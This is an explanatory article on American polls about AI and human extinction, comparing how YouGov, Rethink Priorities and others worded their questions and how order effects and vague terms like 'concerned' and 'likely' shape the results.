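Few writers seem to have cited the four main reports. One exception, Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, summarises the December 2024 survey for the marketing trade publication MarketingProfs. It correctly reports the share concerned about extinction, both overall and among people who say they know a great deal about AI, but doesn't mention that concern had fallen since 2023. It also reports that 72% of respondents were not concerned about losing their jobs or hours to AI. That figure appears to come from subtracting the 28% of workers who were concerned from 100%, so it should refer only to workers and may include some who were unsure.

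There is no sign that campaigners, officials or academics relied on any of the four reports. Campaign groups can pay for surveys with exactly the questions they want answered. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that included questions on how to govern AI development. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours stricter regulation, commissioned its own YouGov poll in July 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an academic study of an event at Harvard, cites that poll but not YouGov's own series.

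Our World in Data uses YouGov's repeated surveys to track two other questions over time: whether workers worry about automation and whether people expect robots to surpass human intelligence. YouGov updates both twice a year, but it has asked about extinction at irregular intervals, which makes those results harder to chart.

Some articles about a "YouGov poll" on AI destroying humanity refer to a different survey. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* cites an October 2025 poll that YouGov conducted for Yahoo, in which 53% of adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The headline says most Americans think AI "will" do so, which overstates the result because the 53% includes people who answered only "somewhat likely". "Most" is also slightly uncertain, because Yahoo/YouGov (2025) gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for the 1,770 respondents, so the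 true figure could be just under half.

### The "profound risks" passage

In YouGov's first April 2023 poll, the extinction question was the last of three. Respondents had just been asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and had answered a question about a pause, which was worded to mention fears of "profound risks". Critics thought these earlier questions could have made people more likely to express concern. Another objection was that the extinction question presupposed that AI could end humanity.

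YouGov tried to address both problems in its second poll. Neither of those questions came before the one about extinction. YouGov first asked how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned people were about extinction from any cause. Respondents then rated the likelihood of nine possible causes, including AI, and said how concerned they were about each one they had not called "impossible".

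Ten per cent said it was impossible for AI to end humanity, and 46% of the whole sample were concerned, the same as before. YouGov also noted that Conjointly, another survey company, had asked the same question and got similar results.

The second poll makes a large order effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out. Removing the "profound risks" passage may have lowered concern, while starting with questions about the end of humanity may have raised it. Sampling error of three or four points could also have hidden a modest change. YouGov could have tested this better by randomly assigning people to different question orders, much as it did with the wording of the pause question.

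People who thought AI could not end humanity would probably have answered "not at all concerned" in the first poll, so adding an "impossible" option would not have changed the 46% much and is a weak test of that figure. But the answers show that few Americans ruled the idea out.

### AI compared with other threats

The second poll also let readers compare AI with eight other threats. The table shows the share of citizens who were at least somewhat concerned about each cause of extinction and the share who thought it at least somewhat likely. A dash means YouGov's article did not give the figure.

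| Possible cause of extinction | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| Pandemic | 53% | – |
| Climate change | 52% | – |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | – |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI ranked fifth by concern but only seventh by likelihood. The difference between the two measures is clearest for an act of God, which 62% thought could plausibly end humanity but only 42% were concerned about. Some religious people may expect the world to end that way without dreading it. For AI the two figures are almost the same, so it is easy to mistake concern for an estimate of likelihood.

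The poll also revealed a problem that YouGov's redesign did not solve. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any particular cause, 43% of people said they were concerned. Anyone concerned that AI or nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be concerned about humanity ending, so no single cause should score higher than 43%, but five did.

For AI the excess was only three points, but the full results are much more inconsistent. Only 17% of respondents were unconcerned about all nine causes, so 83% were concerned about at least one. At least 40% of respondents must therefore have expressed concern about a particular cause after not expressing any about extinction in general.

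YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. For example, people may rate a flood caused by an earthquake as more likely than a flood from any cause, because the earthquake helps them picture it. Alternatively, people may have become more concerned during the survey as they thought about each threat for the first time. Under either explanation, some of the 46% were concerned only because YouGov had mentioned AI. The level of concern is therefore less reliable than changes in it, since YouGov's later surveys also mentioned AI in the question.

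### What Rethink Priorities asked instead

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation closely tied to the effective altruism movement, argued that "concerned" was ambiguous. People could use the word to mean that extinction from AI was probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they felt anxious about it.

Later in April 2023, Rethink Priorities therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately. It recruited people through Prolific, an online pool of paid participants, and kept 2,444 who passed its attention checks. It then used a statistical model to estimate how people of each age, sex, education level, party and so on would answer, and weighted those estimates by each group's share of the population.

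In Rethink Priorities' survey, only 28% of adults worried at least "a fair amount" in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried "a lot" or more. The question was broader than YouGov's because it covered all of AI's negative effects, but stricter because it asked about everyday worry. Rethink Priorities had no comparable figures for other subjects, and few people may worry daily about nuclear war either.

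People who thought AI would do more harm than good were much more likely to worry. Believing that AI could cause extinction within 50 years was also linked to worry, but less strongly. This may be because losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity.

In Rethink Priorities' poll, 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought it was within 50 years. In YouGov's second poll, 44% had considered extinction from AI at least somewhat likely, but YouGov set no time limit, so people could have been thinking about the distant future. Unlike YouGov, Rethink Priorities also offered the answer "slightly likely", which some people who told YouGov "somewhat likely" might have preferred.

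Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were hiding their real views for fear of seeming foolish. It asked them to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who gave that answer themselves. Some people may have understated their own fears, or they may have overestimated other people's, and the survey could not show which.

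When people had to choose the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war, 27% for climate change, 9% for an asteroid and 8% for a pandemic. AI could have been the second choice of many of the other 96%, so the result doesn't show that they dismissed the risk.

In the survey, people who used the internet less often tended to be more concerned about AI, which suggests that online polls are more likely to understate concern than exaggerate it. Rethink Priorities had no data on people who never go online, who were about 7% of adults in 2021.

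A broader objection is that most people have no settled view on AI and extinction. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that answers on an unfamiliar subject were easy to sway and would not affect how people voted. Another pointed out that more than half of young people in one survey thought climate change had doomed humanity, yet European green parties had not surged. Someone replied that green parties often oppose nuclear power, so people worried about the climate might have good reason not to vote for them. Others thought the poll was useful even if opinions were shallow, because it indicated how the public might react if AI became more prominent. Repeated polls in 2023 got similar results, which is some evidence that people weren't purely guessing, but it doesn't show that the same individuals would have given the same answers twice.

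### How much the wording matters

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in their review, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, that poll results depend heavily on how questions are framed. They also distinguish between what people think about AI, how they feel about it and how they act. Questions about AI ending or threatening humanity can get very different answers.

| Question or statement | Date | Share |
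|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity | December 2025 | 77% |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | April 2026 | 45% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity | October 2025 | 53% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | April 2023 | 22% |
| AI is one of up to three most likely causes of extinction | August 2025 | 16% |
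| Agree that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die | May–June 2026 | 22% |
| Agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | July 2023 | 70% |

The 77% figure for concern comes from a December 2025 YouGov survey that asked 1,287 adults about AI posing a threat to humanity. Citing it as fear of extinction would be wrong, because mass unemployment, misinformation or a war fought with AI could all seem like threats to humanity. It is also easier to accept that a threat "could" arise than that an ending "will" happen. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a similar figure in September 2026, with 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Survival is much closer in meaning to extinction, so the high figures may be due more to the idea of a potential threat than to the vagueness of "humanity".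 But the surveys took place at different times, and only an experiment with randomly assigned wordings could settle the question.

Questions about likelihood ask for a belief about the future, but "likely" is almost as vague as "concerned". In Yahoo's poll, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% considered both of these hard-to-reconcile outcomes likely. Many people probably use "somewhat likely" to mean that something could happen, which would also inflate the 53% figure for AI destroying humanity. Respondents' mood could have contributed too, because in the published results the AI questions come after at least 30 others, many of them about the government shutdown and the economy.

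AI looks much less prominent when people have to compare it with other dangers. In August, YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and robots or AI came fifth of 11 named causes, with 16%. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Allowing three choices partly answers the objection to Rethink Priorities' question, since AI could be someone's second or third choice. Yet 43% had been concerned about extinction from AI in June, so most of them probably thought other causes were more likely.

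The statement adapted from Yudkowsky sets a far higher bar than YouGov's usual question, because agreeing with it means thinking that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it. Someone who put the chance at 30% should disagree but could still be very concerned. The low level of agreement therefore doesn't contradict the finding two months earlier that 45% were concerned about extinction. YouGov nevertheless concluded from the poll that "most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat". The statement did not test that, and exactly half of respondents, not a majority, disagreed with it.

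People often agree with survey statements because agreeing is easier, but that doesn't seem to have raised agreement with this one much. Majorities of 54% to 83% agreed with the four other statements in the same poll, which came from Pope Leo XIV and the heads of Google and OpenAI. YouGov did not tell respondents who had made any of the statements, so opinions of Yudkowsky can't explain the low figure.

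The 70% comes from the AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,001 voters, which used a statement that hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders had signed in May 2023. The statement placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority. A person can agree with it while thinking extinction very unlikely, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. Respondents also don't have to say what they would give up to reduce the risk. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same wording. The two groups answered at different times and in different settings, so the gap may not be due only to who they were.
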